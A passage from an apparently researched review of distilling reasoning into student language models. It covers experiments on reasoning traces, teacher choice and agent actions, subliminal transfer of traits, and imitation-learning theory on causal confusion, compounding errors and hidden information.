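These counts are not adjusted for response length, which weakens them considerably as evidence. On MATH500, the student tried a new angle or approach 5.4 times per response, but its responses averaged 4,239 tokens, so the rate was about 1.3 per thousand tokens. The base model did so less than once per response, but its responses averaged only 603 tokens, so its rate could have been the same. The student certainly kept trying for longer, but it may not have changed approach at a higher rate.

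Another experiment gives better evidence that the student had learned more than its teacher's vocabulary. The researchers blocked it from writing the words that most distinguished its output from DAPO's, including "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "but". Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, so it kept three-quarters of its gain over the base model. Li, Cao and colleagues had found nearly the same proportion when they removed such words from the training traces. With the words blocked, GPT-4o still counted more than half as many instances of each behaviour as before. In one solution, the student switched to Chinese to write that there might be a better method, then went back to English.

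### Matching the traces to the student

Not every student benefits from long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems, using either long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview or short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The Qwen2.5 students averaged these scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

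| Student's parameters | After long traces | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% |

Among Llama students, long traces began to help between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Size may matter mainly because small models know less, since long traces hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than the general model of the same size. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, better than with either kind alone.

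The amount of training text matters too. DeepSeek's smallest R1 student has 1.5 billion parameters, yet it scored 83.9% on MATH500 and 28.9% on AIME 2024, well ahead of GPT-4o. It started from a mathematics-specialised base and learned from about a hundred times as many examples as Li, Yue and colleagues used. The difficulty they found is therefore probably in learning long reasoning from a few thousand traces, and a small student may overcome it with more traces.

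The best reasoner is also not always the best teacher. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teacher models each write reasoning traces for 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models, the students, on each set. How well a teacher reasoned only weakly predicted how well its students did, with an average rank correlation of 0.23. Four of the five students learned more from a Qwen teacher with 4 billion parameters than from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, though for one of the four the difference was negligible.

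To predict which teacher would suit which student, the researchers devised the *rank-surprisal ratio*. They run a trace through the untrained student and record two numbers for each token. The *surprisal* is −log p, the same penalty that SFT charges. The *rank* is the token's place in the student's list of likely next tokens, where 1 is the favourite. The score for the trace is

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

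and lower is better. Three invented tokens show what it rewards:

| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already expected | 90% | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| Unlikely but near the top of the list | 10% | 2 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| Alien to the student | 0.1% | 80 | 6.91 | 11.6 |

A student learns little from text it would have written anyway, and it has trouble learning from text unlike anything it would write. The ratio favours text in between, with continuations that the student ranks among its likelier options but seldom produces. Its average rank correlation with the students' results was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for rank alone. However, the ratio has no theoretical basis, and it is sensitive to the cap on rank. Lowering the cap from 100 to 50, or removing it, reduces the correlation to about 0.70. When the researchers also used the ratio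 to choose training data, picking one of 33 traces for each problem, the largest student averaged 78.6%, compared with 70.2% for random picks and 77.4% for the best single teacher.

A teacher that is a poor match for a student on a small training set may still be the better choice on a large one. In these experiments, which used 5,000 problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.1% after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 15.2% after training on gpt-oss-120b's. Li, Xi and colleagues had used about 500,000 problems with the same student and teachers, and found that gpt-oss-120b's traces gave better results. The benchmarks also differed, but a natural explanation is that a student needs many examples to get used to an unfamiliar way of reasoning before it can benefit from the quality of that reasoning.

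Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, replaced a teacher's reasoning traces but kept its answers. The training data were 5,000 coding examples by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Wang trained a generator to write a reasoning trace in the style of Qwen models from a question and its answer, and a critic to tell these traces from real ones. Replacing Fable 5's traces with the generated ones raised the student's score from 64.6% to 68.3% on HumanEval+ and from 52.4% to 59.5% on MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks.

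The first of these gains amounts to six problems, and Wang trained each student only once. The HumanEval+ score of the student trained on Fable 5's own traces also swung from 66.5% to 33.5% and back during training. The MBPP+ result is more convincing because the rewritten traces led at all five checkpoints. Wang, who is promoting a data service built on the method, suspects that a familiar style is easier to learn from. But a familiar style was not enough, since a student trained on traces and answers by Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model from its own family, scored only 47.0% and 24.6%. The generator also had the answer before it wrote, so the student learned from derivations that had not been used to find the answer.

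### Whole traces, cut traces and bare actions

Tasks in which a model has to act provide a test that depends less on the wording of the traces. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, had Gemini 3 Pro carry out tasks on six websites, such as editing a product listing or posting in a forum. They kept 2,322 successful runs and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on them. Each step included about a thousand characters of reasoning, followed by an action such as a click. They then altered the reasoning and tested the students on 381 new tasks on the same kinds of site:

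| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 31.0% |
| Actions with full reasoning | 41.5% |
| Actions with no reasoning | 33.6% |
| Reasoning cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Reasoning cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |

The student trained on heavily cut reasoning did worse than the untrained one, although it saw the same successful actions as the others. Lù and Reddy suggest that it learned to stop mid-thought, which is worse than not writing its thoughts at all. If the reasoning did not help the student act, cutting it short should have done little harm. The student trained on full reasoning also improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on a business platform absent from its training data, so it had learned more than the layout of the six training websites.

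One might conclude that a student needs the whole trace. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, found that it doesn't. Their students were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, models that already reason well on single questions but do badly on long tasks. The teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, worked on AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday applications for a user, and on software repairs of the kind in SWE-bench. One version of the training data contained the teacher's full reasoning. A second left the reasoning space empty and kept only the actions, stripped of all commentary. A third added a summary of at most two sentences after the empty space. During training, the researchers also penalised the student for drifting from its original behaviour on unrelated prompts. At test time, every student could reason before acting:

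| Student and test | Before training | Full reasoning | Actions only | Actions and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AppWorld | 7.3% | 29.2% | 17.9% | 34.5% |
| 32B, AppWorld | 11.5% | 27.8% | 25.4% | 29.8% |
| 4B, SWE-bench | 2.7% | 3.9% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| 32B, SWE-bench | 5.8% | 21.1% | 14.3% | 21.7% |

Summaries were much better than full reasoning for the smaller student on SWE-bench, but their small lead for the larger student is within the variation between runs. Summaries helped only when they were outside the reasoning space. The cut traces in the web experiment were inside that space, where they taught the student a broken way of thinking. These results are consistent if a student can do without its teacher's reasoning but is harmed by training on a damaged version of it.

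The students trained on actions alone had no reasoning style to copy, yet they did better while thinking in their own words. Part of the improvement came from persistence, since the untrained 4-billion-parameter student averaged only ten responses per SWE-bench task, compared with 58 after training on actions. But on AppWorld, the larger student more than doubled its success rate while its average number of responses rose only from 12.9 to 13.8. It must have chosen better actions, whether because it had learned how the applications work or because it planned better. Training on actions by a stronger teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, raised the smaller student's success rate on AppWorld to 35.1%, and adding the summaries that OpenAI provides in place of the model's hidden reasoning raised it to 48.2%.

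### Traits that no reader can find in the text

Imitation can also pass on traits that the training text never mentions. Researchers first described this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists also preferred owls, even though the researchers had filtered out anything that looked like a reference to owls. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model or very similar ones.

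A simplified calculation shows why. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its preference. On any given text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of the outputs' sensitivities to the weights. One step of training towards those outputs, with squared error as the loss and a small step size η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap of that step with the teacher's own change is

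Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, the student moves at least slightly in the direction that the teacher moved, and the preference can come along. When the two models start from different weights, the argument fails.

A similar effect does cross between model families, but for a different reason. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned open models on answers from various teacher models to about 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every example that mentioned an AI model or laboratory. They then asked each fine-tuned model who had made it. OLMo-3-32B, a base model, identified itself as Claude in 2.8% of responses after training on human-written answers, and in 52.8% after training on answers by Claude Sonnet 4. It identified itself as GPT in 45.5% of responses after training on the human-written answers, and in 70.5% after training on answers by GPT-4o. Answers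 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on how it identified itself.

The likely explanation is that recent pretraining data contain a lot of text by and about chatbots. A model trained on such data has learned what Claude's writing looks like and that its writer claims to be Claude, so when the model learns to write in that style, it also calls itself Claude. Pythia, an older base model, did not show this effect. Students also tended to name older and better-known models from the teacher's family instead of the actual teacher.

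To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in crude "caveman" English without formatting. They then repeated the training with the three instruction-tuned students that had responded most strongly to the original answers. The effect nearly disappeared in two of them. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of claiming to be Claude still rose by 28 percentage points, compared with 66 for the original answers, so something in the content also identified the teacher. These were single training runs, and the test had only 22 questions.

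After this training, a large Qwen model claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of responses, but it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time the researchers asked, whereas Claude hedged. Surface imitation can therefore change what a model says about itself without changing its positions. Both effects show that a student can learn something invisible in its training text, but the student learned a preference or a name, which is not evidence that skills can be passed on the same way.

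### Whether the student could already do it

The experiments with agents contradict the claim that students copy only style, because a student trained on actions alone learned to act more successfully. It remains possible that every step in the student's new solutions was already within its ability. Even a pass@k curve that stays above the base model's, like the R1 student's, cannot rule this out.

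Suppose that solving a problem takes 13 correct decisions and that the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 8,000 attempts, so a test with 1,024 attempts would find a solution only 12% of the time. If distillation raises the chance of each correct decision to 90%, the student will solve the problem in about one attempt out of four. Distillation has then only made the model more consistent at decisions it could already make, although on a graph of pass@k it can look as if only the student can solve the problem.

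The student trained on 920 traces probably improved in roughly this way, since so few problems can't have taught it much new mathematics. Whether to call the result a new ability is partly a matter of definition, though the difference between a success rate of one in 8,000 and one in four matters to someone who needs the problem solved. But the two accounts lead to different predictions about a student that hardly ever gets a particular step right, because any improvement there would have to come from the training text.

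The smaller chemistry student model in Aneesh and colleagues' experiment comes closest to such a case, but it learned from correct answers as well as its teacher's explanations, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

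## The view that some abilities cannot be learned from outputs alone

The experiments so far measured how much particular students gained from particular teachers, but some researchers make the broader claim that a student cannot learn certain abilities from a teacher's outputs, however many it sees. Most of their arguments come from robotics and the theory of imitation learning, in which a learner watches an expert and tries to act the same way. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the learner to predict the expert's next action from recorded examples. SFT on a teacher's text is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions.

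The SFT loss is lowest when the student's output distribution matches the teacher's, so an obstacle to imitation must either keep the student from reaching that match or arise in situations that the teacher's outputs don't cover. We can tell these apart by imagining a student that has unlimited demonstrations and can represent anything its teacher does. An obstacle that would remain for this student makes imitation impossible rather than just impractical.

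### A robot that cannot do what it is shown

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about three seconds on 95% of tries, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. We want the robot to succeed slowly, which the person never demonstrates. Christiano claims that under many natural definitions, the robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time.

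Whether that is true depends on the definition. Each try has one of three results: a fast success, a slow success or a failure. The person's probabilities for these are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. If the robot fails with probability f, its probabilities are 0, 1 − f and f. The KL divergence from robot to human averages the logarithm of the robot's probability divided by the human's, over the things the robot does. For a robot that always fails, it is

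KL(robot ‖ human) = 1 · ln(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats

If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, it does something the human has zero probability of doing, and the divergence becomes infinite. Christiano is right for this direction of the divergence, since only a policy that always fails has a finite score.

Behaviour cloning minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(human ‖ robot), which averages over what the human does. Because the robot never stacks the blocks fast, as the human usually does, this divergence is infinite whatever the robot chooses, so minimising it does not favour failure.

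Christiano also claims that constant failure makes the robot hardest to tell from the human. A natural measure of that is total variation, half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. For any failure rate of 5% or more, it is

½ · [0.95 + (f − 0.05) + (1 − f)] = 0.95

An observer who saw a single try and had to guess whose it was would be right 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always failed or failed only as often as the human. Constant failure ties for best here and does not win. (It does come out slightly ahead if the observer has to state a probability and the score is logarithmic, as in many methods that train an imitator against a discriminator.)

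The infinities are partly an artefact of saying that the robot can *never* stack fast. A language model gives every token some probability, so a fairer comparison lets the robot manage a fast success 1% of the time:

| Measure | Otherwise always fails | Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| KL(robot ‖ human), no fast successes | 3.0 | Infinite |
| KL(human ‖ robot), no fast successes | Infinite | Infinite |
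| KL(human ‖ robot), 1% fast successes | 4.18 | 4.33 |
| Total variation, no fast successes | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Now behaviour cloning favours failure too, though by only 0.15 nats. The human's failures appear in the training data and slow successes don't, so the loss rewards the robot for failing but not for succeeding slowly. An imitator that can't do what its teacher does therefore still gets no reward for a good substitute that the teacher never uses, although the argument is weaker after the change of direction.

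The students that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers were in a similar position whenever they lacked a fact. Admitting ignorance would have been a good substitute, but ChatGPT had the fact and did not need to give such an answer. On-policy distillation, which scores the student's own text against the teacher's probabilities, uses the robot-to-human direction, which can penalize a sensible answer much more heavily if the teacher would be unlikely to give it.

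The best reply is to change what counts as a match. If the trainer records only whether the blocks ended up stacked, a robot that stacks them slowly 95% of the time matches the human perfectly, and both divergences are zero. But somebody has to decide that speed doesn't matter, because the demonstrations don't show whether it does. Christiano's fallback is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. He calls this the only response that researchers understand, but hopes to avoid some of the problems of maximisation.

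More demonstrations would not help this robot, but a faster arm would. For language models, the argument is therefore about capacity, and it applies most strongly when a small student model learns from a much larger teacher.

### Effects that look like causes

A learner that is fully capable of acting like the expert can still misidentify the reasons for the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from a camera inside the car. The camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driver's braking very well, but on the road the network never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it has braked. A second network, with the dashboard masked, has to rely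 on seeing pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

The loss barely penalizes a policy that repeats the previous frame's action. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each. The policy is wrong only at the ten frames where braking starts and the ten where it stops, so it predicts 98% of the driver's actions. But if it controls a moving car that is not already braking, it will never brake, because it only repeats its own last action.

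de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to what the learner could see, for instance as a small number in the corner of an Atari game. They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations with and without the extra information, until both made almost no errors on held-out expert data. The networks with more information earned less reward. In Pong, they predicted the expert *better* than the others and played worse.

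Something similar happens without any artificial hint. de Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results from a realistic driving simulator, in which one network saw the car's recent path and the other did not:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
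| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A car's recent path reveals what the driver just did, and drivers mostly keep doing it, so a model trained to imitate them can often predict the next action by repeating the last one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a common special case of causal confusion. A language model is always exposed to it because its context contains all its own earlier tokens. A student model might write "this is correct" after "let me check", whether or not the check succeeded, because the teacher's text nearly always goes that way. The driving and game experiments show that a low loss doesn't rule this out, but none of them shows that it happens in language models.

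More data would solve part of the problem. The recording contains ten frames in which the light is off, a pedestrian has appeared and the driver brakes, and a learner that fitted those frames exactly would brake too. With many more demonstrations, the networks with extra information caught up in some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks but not in others.

Suppose a learner is trained on recordings of a driver who always brakes the moment a pedestrian appears. One policy that fits the recordings is to brake whenever a pedestrian is in view. Another is to brake when a pedestrian has only just appeared, or when one is in view and the brake light is already on. The two policies agree on every frame the driver produced, but they disagree when a pedestrian has been in view for a second and the car isn't braking, which happens if the learner misses the first frame. No number of recordings of this driver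 can show which policy is right.

An intervention, in which someone sets the situation instead of waiting for it to arise, can settle which features cause the expert's actions. With n observed features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any of these sets, find the states where its actions differ most from set to set, and ask the expert what to do there. If no expert is available, they let the network act using different sets and compare the rewards. Both methods use more than the expert's recorded outputs.

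Other remedies need less. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the experimenter can choose the state in which a run starts. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that influences the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* describes a remedy that works from recordings alone. It can do so because its designers add an assumption to the data, namely that the previous action is the misleading feature.

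### Errors that lead to more errors

The learner that misses the first frame is an example of a more general problem. A small mistake takes the learner to a state the expert would not have reached, where its training is less relevant and it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much these successive mistakes can harm performance.

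Take a task of T steps in which each wrong action costs 1. In the states that the expert visits, the learner is wrong with probability ε. In the worst case, its first mistake leaves it so lost that every later action is wrong as well. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it then costs T − t + 1. Adding up over all the steps gives

ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

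With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound εT² is 10 mistakes per run. The sum itself is 5.05, and an exact calculation gives 4.9. A learner that is right 99.9% of the time would, on average, make mistakes for about a twentieth of each run. Most runs would have no mistakes, but in the 9.5% that do, the learner would make mistakes for about half the run.

Suppose the expert can also comment on the states that the learner reaches by itself, and that training brings the error rate down to ε in *those* states. Each step then adds ε, for a total of εT, or 0.1 mistakes per run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a more general version, in which the learner's extra cost is at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Their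 proof starts with the expert in control of the whole run and hands control to the learner one step at a time. Each of the T handovers adds at most uε.

The size of u depends on the task. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the lane can steer back within a few steps, so u is small. If the first mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again even if the learner can ask an expert.

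To get the low error rate, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that first trains a learner on the expert's runs. The learner then acts, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the algorithm retrains the learner on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the data include the kinds of situations that the learner's mistakes lead to. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, with a human as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

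For years, researchers took the quadratic bound as proof that recordings are inherently worse than interaction on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is not. They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the SFT loss, and assumed that the learner chooses from a set Π of policies that includes the expert's. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

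8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies in the set, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. If a run earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the learner chooses among a million policies, then 1,400 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. That holds for solutions of ten steps and of ten thousand.

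Foster and colleagues analyze whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. A run with a disagreement can lose at most R. The logarithmic loss directly limits the chance of any disagreement, at a rate that depends on the number of demonstrations and not on their length.

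This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. A learner with ε = 0.001 over 100 steps can still average 4.9 mistakes. Their analysis held ε fixed as tasks grew longer, but a longer demonstration also contains more information about the expert. If the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, ε should fall as T rises. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method can do better in all cases.

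Their experiments mostly agree. The gap between learner and expert did not grow with task length for a simulated walking robot or in the Atari game Beamrider, but it did in a small language task that required closing open brackets in the right order. Longer sequences in the bracket task need a more complicated expert, so the size of the policy set, |Π|, rises with length.

The reply is convincing for a student that can represent its teacher. Learning is slower if the teacher writes a different text each time, because the error then shrinks with the square root of n. But the length of the task still doesn't matter when only a right answer is rewarded. The reply is less convincing for a student much smaller than its teacher. Foster and colleagues show that for a simpler version of behaviour cloning, which counts wrong actions, the damage can grow with the length of the task if even the best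 available policy errs at some rate per step. An interactive learner, which can consult the expert, may also need to learn less. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any error is easy to repair at the second step. A learner with only recordings has to master the first step, while an interactive learner only has to learn the repair.

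The length of the task matters again if the expert makes mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that takes its intended action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise slips. The student sees the slips but has to do as well as the expert would without them. The number of recorded runs it needs grows roughly in proportion to (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. With slips on 1% of steps, that factor is 2.7 for a 100-step task and about 23,000 for a 1,000-step task. Roughly, this is because runs without a slip become too rare to learn from as the task gets longer. If the student can query the same faulty expert in the states it reaches itself, the requirement grows only as a power of H.

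An ability that takes exponential resources to learn can still be learned in principle, and Sriraman and colleagues measure the student against an ideal that the teacher doesn't meet. Developers also discard many faulty runs when they keep only traces with right answers. In a test on GSM8K, querying the teacher worked much better than SFT when the teacher sampled at a temperature of 4, which makes its output far more random than usual. With an ordinary teacher, the two methods performed about equally.

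Reasoning traces also suit imitation better than the expert runs in this theory do, because a model such as DeepSeek-R1 makes mistakes in its traces and backtracks from some of them. Its students therefore train on examples of recovery, but the teacher's mistakes may not be the ones a weaker student makes.

### Demonstrators who know more than the learner

Foster and colleagues' guarantee also fails when the expert acts on something the learner can't observe. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model trained on many recordings that leave out the tip correctly learns that experts open each box half the time and that whichever box they open contains the prize.

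The model predicts experts perfectly but errs when it has to choose a box itself. It opens one at random, as its training suggests, and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the chance is only 50%. In the recordings, the choice of box was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew, but the model's own choice provides no such evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a *self-delusion*. The remedy in probability theory is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that it learns from their results but not from the fact that it took them.

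The mistake can compound over many steps. In another of their examples, the learner repeatedly picks one of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3, wins nothing, and treats its own choice as an expert's. The choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by six (0.6 against 0.1). The loss divides those odds by only three (0.25 against 0.75), so they double overall even though the imitator lost.

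Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds each. The deluded imitator settled on the best machine in one run and mostly chose a wrong one in the other two. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions found the best machine in all three.

More data or a larger model would not remove this bias, because the model has already learned the correct distribution of what experts do. Even a collection containing every possible sequence of choices and results would not help, because an unseen fact influenced all of them. If the imitator opens a different box from the one in the recording, the recording can't show what should come next. Of the five arguments, this one makes the clearest case for a real impossibility.

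There are two good replies to this argument. Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion disappears if nothing is hidden, and hardly matters if the observations soon reveal what was hidden. A long prompt, for example, may tell a language model most of what it needs to know about a user's intentions. Where the information does stay hidden, an expert who knows it can watch the learner act and say at each step what it would have done instead. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas here the learner needs the expert's comments even if its predictions are perfect. With recordings alone, the trainer has to add assumptions about what the hidden facts might be, and Ortega and colleagues said that how to do this was an open problem.

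Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, applies the same reasoning to questions that a model ought to ask. A human demonstrator who knows something has no need to ask about it. A model trained to imitate the human asks just as rarely, even when it lacks the information. It then has to act as the human would, and its best imitation is to draw a guess from its prior beliefs and behave as if it had observed the guess to be true. The formula for the imitator's behaviour makes this plain:

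P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) · P(h)

Here x is the action and h is the hidden information. Sampling from the left side is the same as sampling an h at random and then acting on it with full confidence.

A model might learn from a travel agent's chats without seeing the agent's screen, which shows each customer's preferred airport. The agent never asks customers which airport they prefer, so the model doesn't learn to ask. If half the customers prefer one airport, 30% a second and 20% a third, the model books the airports at those same rates, but without access to each customer's preference. It confirms every booking with as much certainty as the agent did, but is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time.

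Gao thinks the worst thing about this failure is that it is silent. A trainer can try to give the model everything the demonstrator knew, but if anything is missing, nothing in the model's response will show it. A user could detect the uncertainty by asking for the same booking several times and seeing the airport change, but few users would do that. It is less dangerous for the model to know more than its demonstrator. It will then ask unnecessary questions and ignore the answers, which makes it look less capable than it is. The model can also lack a skill rather than a fact about the world. If the demonstrator is better at mental arithmetic than the model, the model will use a calculator too rarely.

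Gao expects reinforcement learning to improve calibration, because confident wrong guesses lose reward, though a badly chosen reward brings Goodhart problems of its own.

How far either argument applies to distillation depends on what information the teacher had. Teacher and student usually receive the same prompt, in which case no fact about the particular example is hidden from the student. The teacher has more general knowledge, but the student can learn facts that stay the same across examples from enough text, so that obstacle is practical. The obstacle in the arithmetic case is also practical, since a larger student could close the gap.

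Some training sets leave out information that the teacher used to write its outputs. In the chemistry experiment of Aneesh and colleagues, the teacher could see the recorded product of each reaction while it wrote its explanations. The students still improved a great deal, presumably because the product depends mostly on the starting materials, which they could see. But the explanations they learned from came from a teacher that already knew the answer and so had no need to express doubt. Students would be missing more if the teacher had search results, private instructions or notes from an earlier conversation, because they could not work those out from the prompt.

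### Copying a learner without its learning

All these arguments concern a skill that stays fixed while the student copies it. In March 2026, a researcher argued that imitation also fails to pass on the ability to keep learning. Suppose a deep Q-network, a program that learns video games by trial and error and adjusts its weights as it plays, learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. A transformer is trained to predict the network's moves throughout that process. Then the transformer's weights are frozen and it plays on by itself. If it had acquired the network's ability to learn, it would go on improving for another ten million moves, until it played in ways it had never seen.

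The researcher thinks a frozen transformer could not reproduce the Q-network's improvement, which happened because a learning rule changed the network's weights millions of times. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its context. Similarly, a model might imitate Joe as he is today and as he will be after a month of studying category theory. But on this view, it could not imitate the month of study in a way that would carry over to a field absent from its training data.

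The same researcher accepts that an ideal imitator would succeed. With unlimited computing power, it could consider every possible program and find that the Q-network together with its learning rule best explained the record. The outputs therefore contain the necessary information, and the argument is about what a transformer can extract and run. This limit is also less specific to imitation than it first appears, because a frozen transformer trained with RL would face it too. The researcher agrees, and one critic said that the objection was really to the architecture.

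The most common objection is that a model can write down each conclusion and build on it, as it does in a reasoning trace. One critic suggested that a model could invent a concept, write itself a clear explanation, and then use the stored results of processing that explanation much as it would use new weights. Reinforcement learning might teach the model to write explanations suited to how it processes text.

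The researcher answers with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. To follow a sentence about eigenvectors, the model must already understand matrices, which in turn depend on earlier ideas. A person would spend weeks learning the early chapters, and then the later ones would make sense. The model's weights don't change as it reads, and any notes it takes are just more text to read with those same weights. The researcher predicts that it would fail at hard questions the books don't answer.

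Nobody had run this experiment when the researcher made the prediction, and the critic's reply has some merit. An explanation can build on what the model has already learned, and a model that detects a failure to understand one passage can look for another. Long reasoning traces already let models solve problems that need more steps than they have layers, so notes clearly extend what frozen weights can do. Experiments are needed to determine how much notes help with a whole body of new ideas. The critic also doubted that most useful work requires so much new learning, since models are already trained on so many fields.

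Others proposed periodically fine-tuning a model on its own best work. The model would accumulate experience of a job in its context for a few months, and the next training run would transfer that experience into the weights. A method published in February 2026 converts a document directly into a small weight update, without a separate round of fine-tuning. The researcher doesn't count this method as real continual learning, and doubts that models training on their own output could invent useful new concepts and get them into their weights. Even if such a system worked, the researcher adds, the learning would come from the updating procedure rather than from imitation.

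That last point keeps the narrow claim defensible but makes it much less important in practice, because a developer who wants a system that keeps learning cares only whether it works, not whether the learning comes from imitation or fine-tuning. Known difficulties include turning records of a model's work into useful training examples and adding new knowledge without damaging old abilities. One critic also argued that imitation could help improve the updating procedure itself. If a developer has a family of learning algorithms that includes something close to the teacher's, watching the teacher could show which one fits best. The researcher agreed that this works in principle.

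A few published experiments trained transformers on records of RL programs learning, and reported that the transformers learned to learn. The researcher distrusts these results because a student trained on a record of a program discovering a winning strategy can simply use that strategy. A better test would be to cut the record off before the teacher had finished improving and check whether the student kept improving past that point. In the discussion that followed, one participant cited a graph as an example of a student outperforming its teacher, then conceded that the student had probably trained on later stages of the teacher's progress than the graph showed.

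Learning can be copied on a very small scale, however. Another participant trained a small recurrent network on 50-step runs to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines, and reported that the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. That algorithm stores only how often it has tried each machine and how well each has paid. A deep Q-network stores what it has learned in all of its weights, so an imitator would have far more to track.

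## Does the student learn when to think longer, or only to write more?

Reasoning well requires judging how much work a problem needs. A good mathematician adds 7 and 5 without pausing, may spend a day on an olympiad problem, and stops checking once the answer is secure. A student model can learn that traces are long from almost any of its examples, because length is a surface feature. To learn which problems need a long trace, it has to respond to something about the problem or about its own progress. Two student models can have the same average trace length even if only one has learned this, but comparing their lengths problem by problem should reveal the difference.

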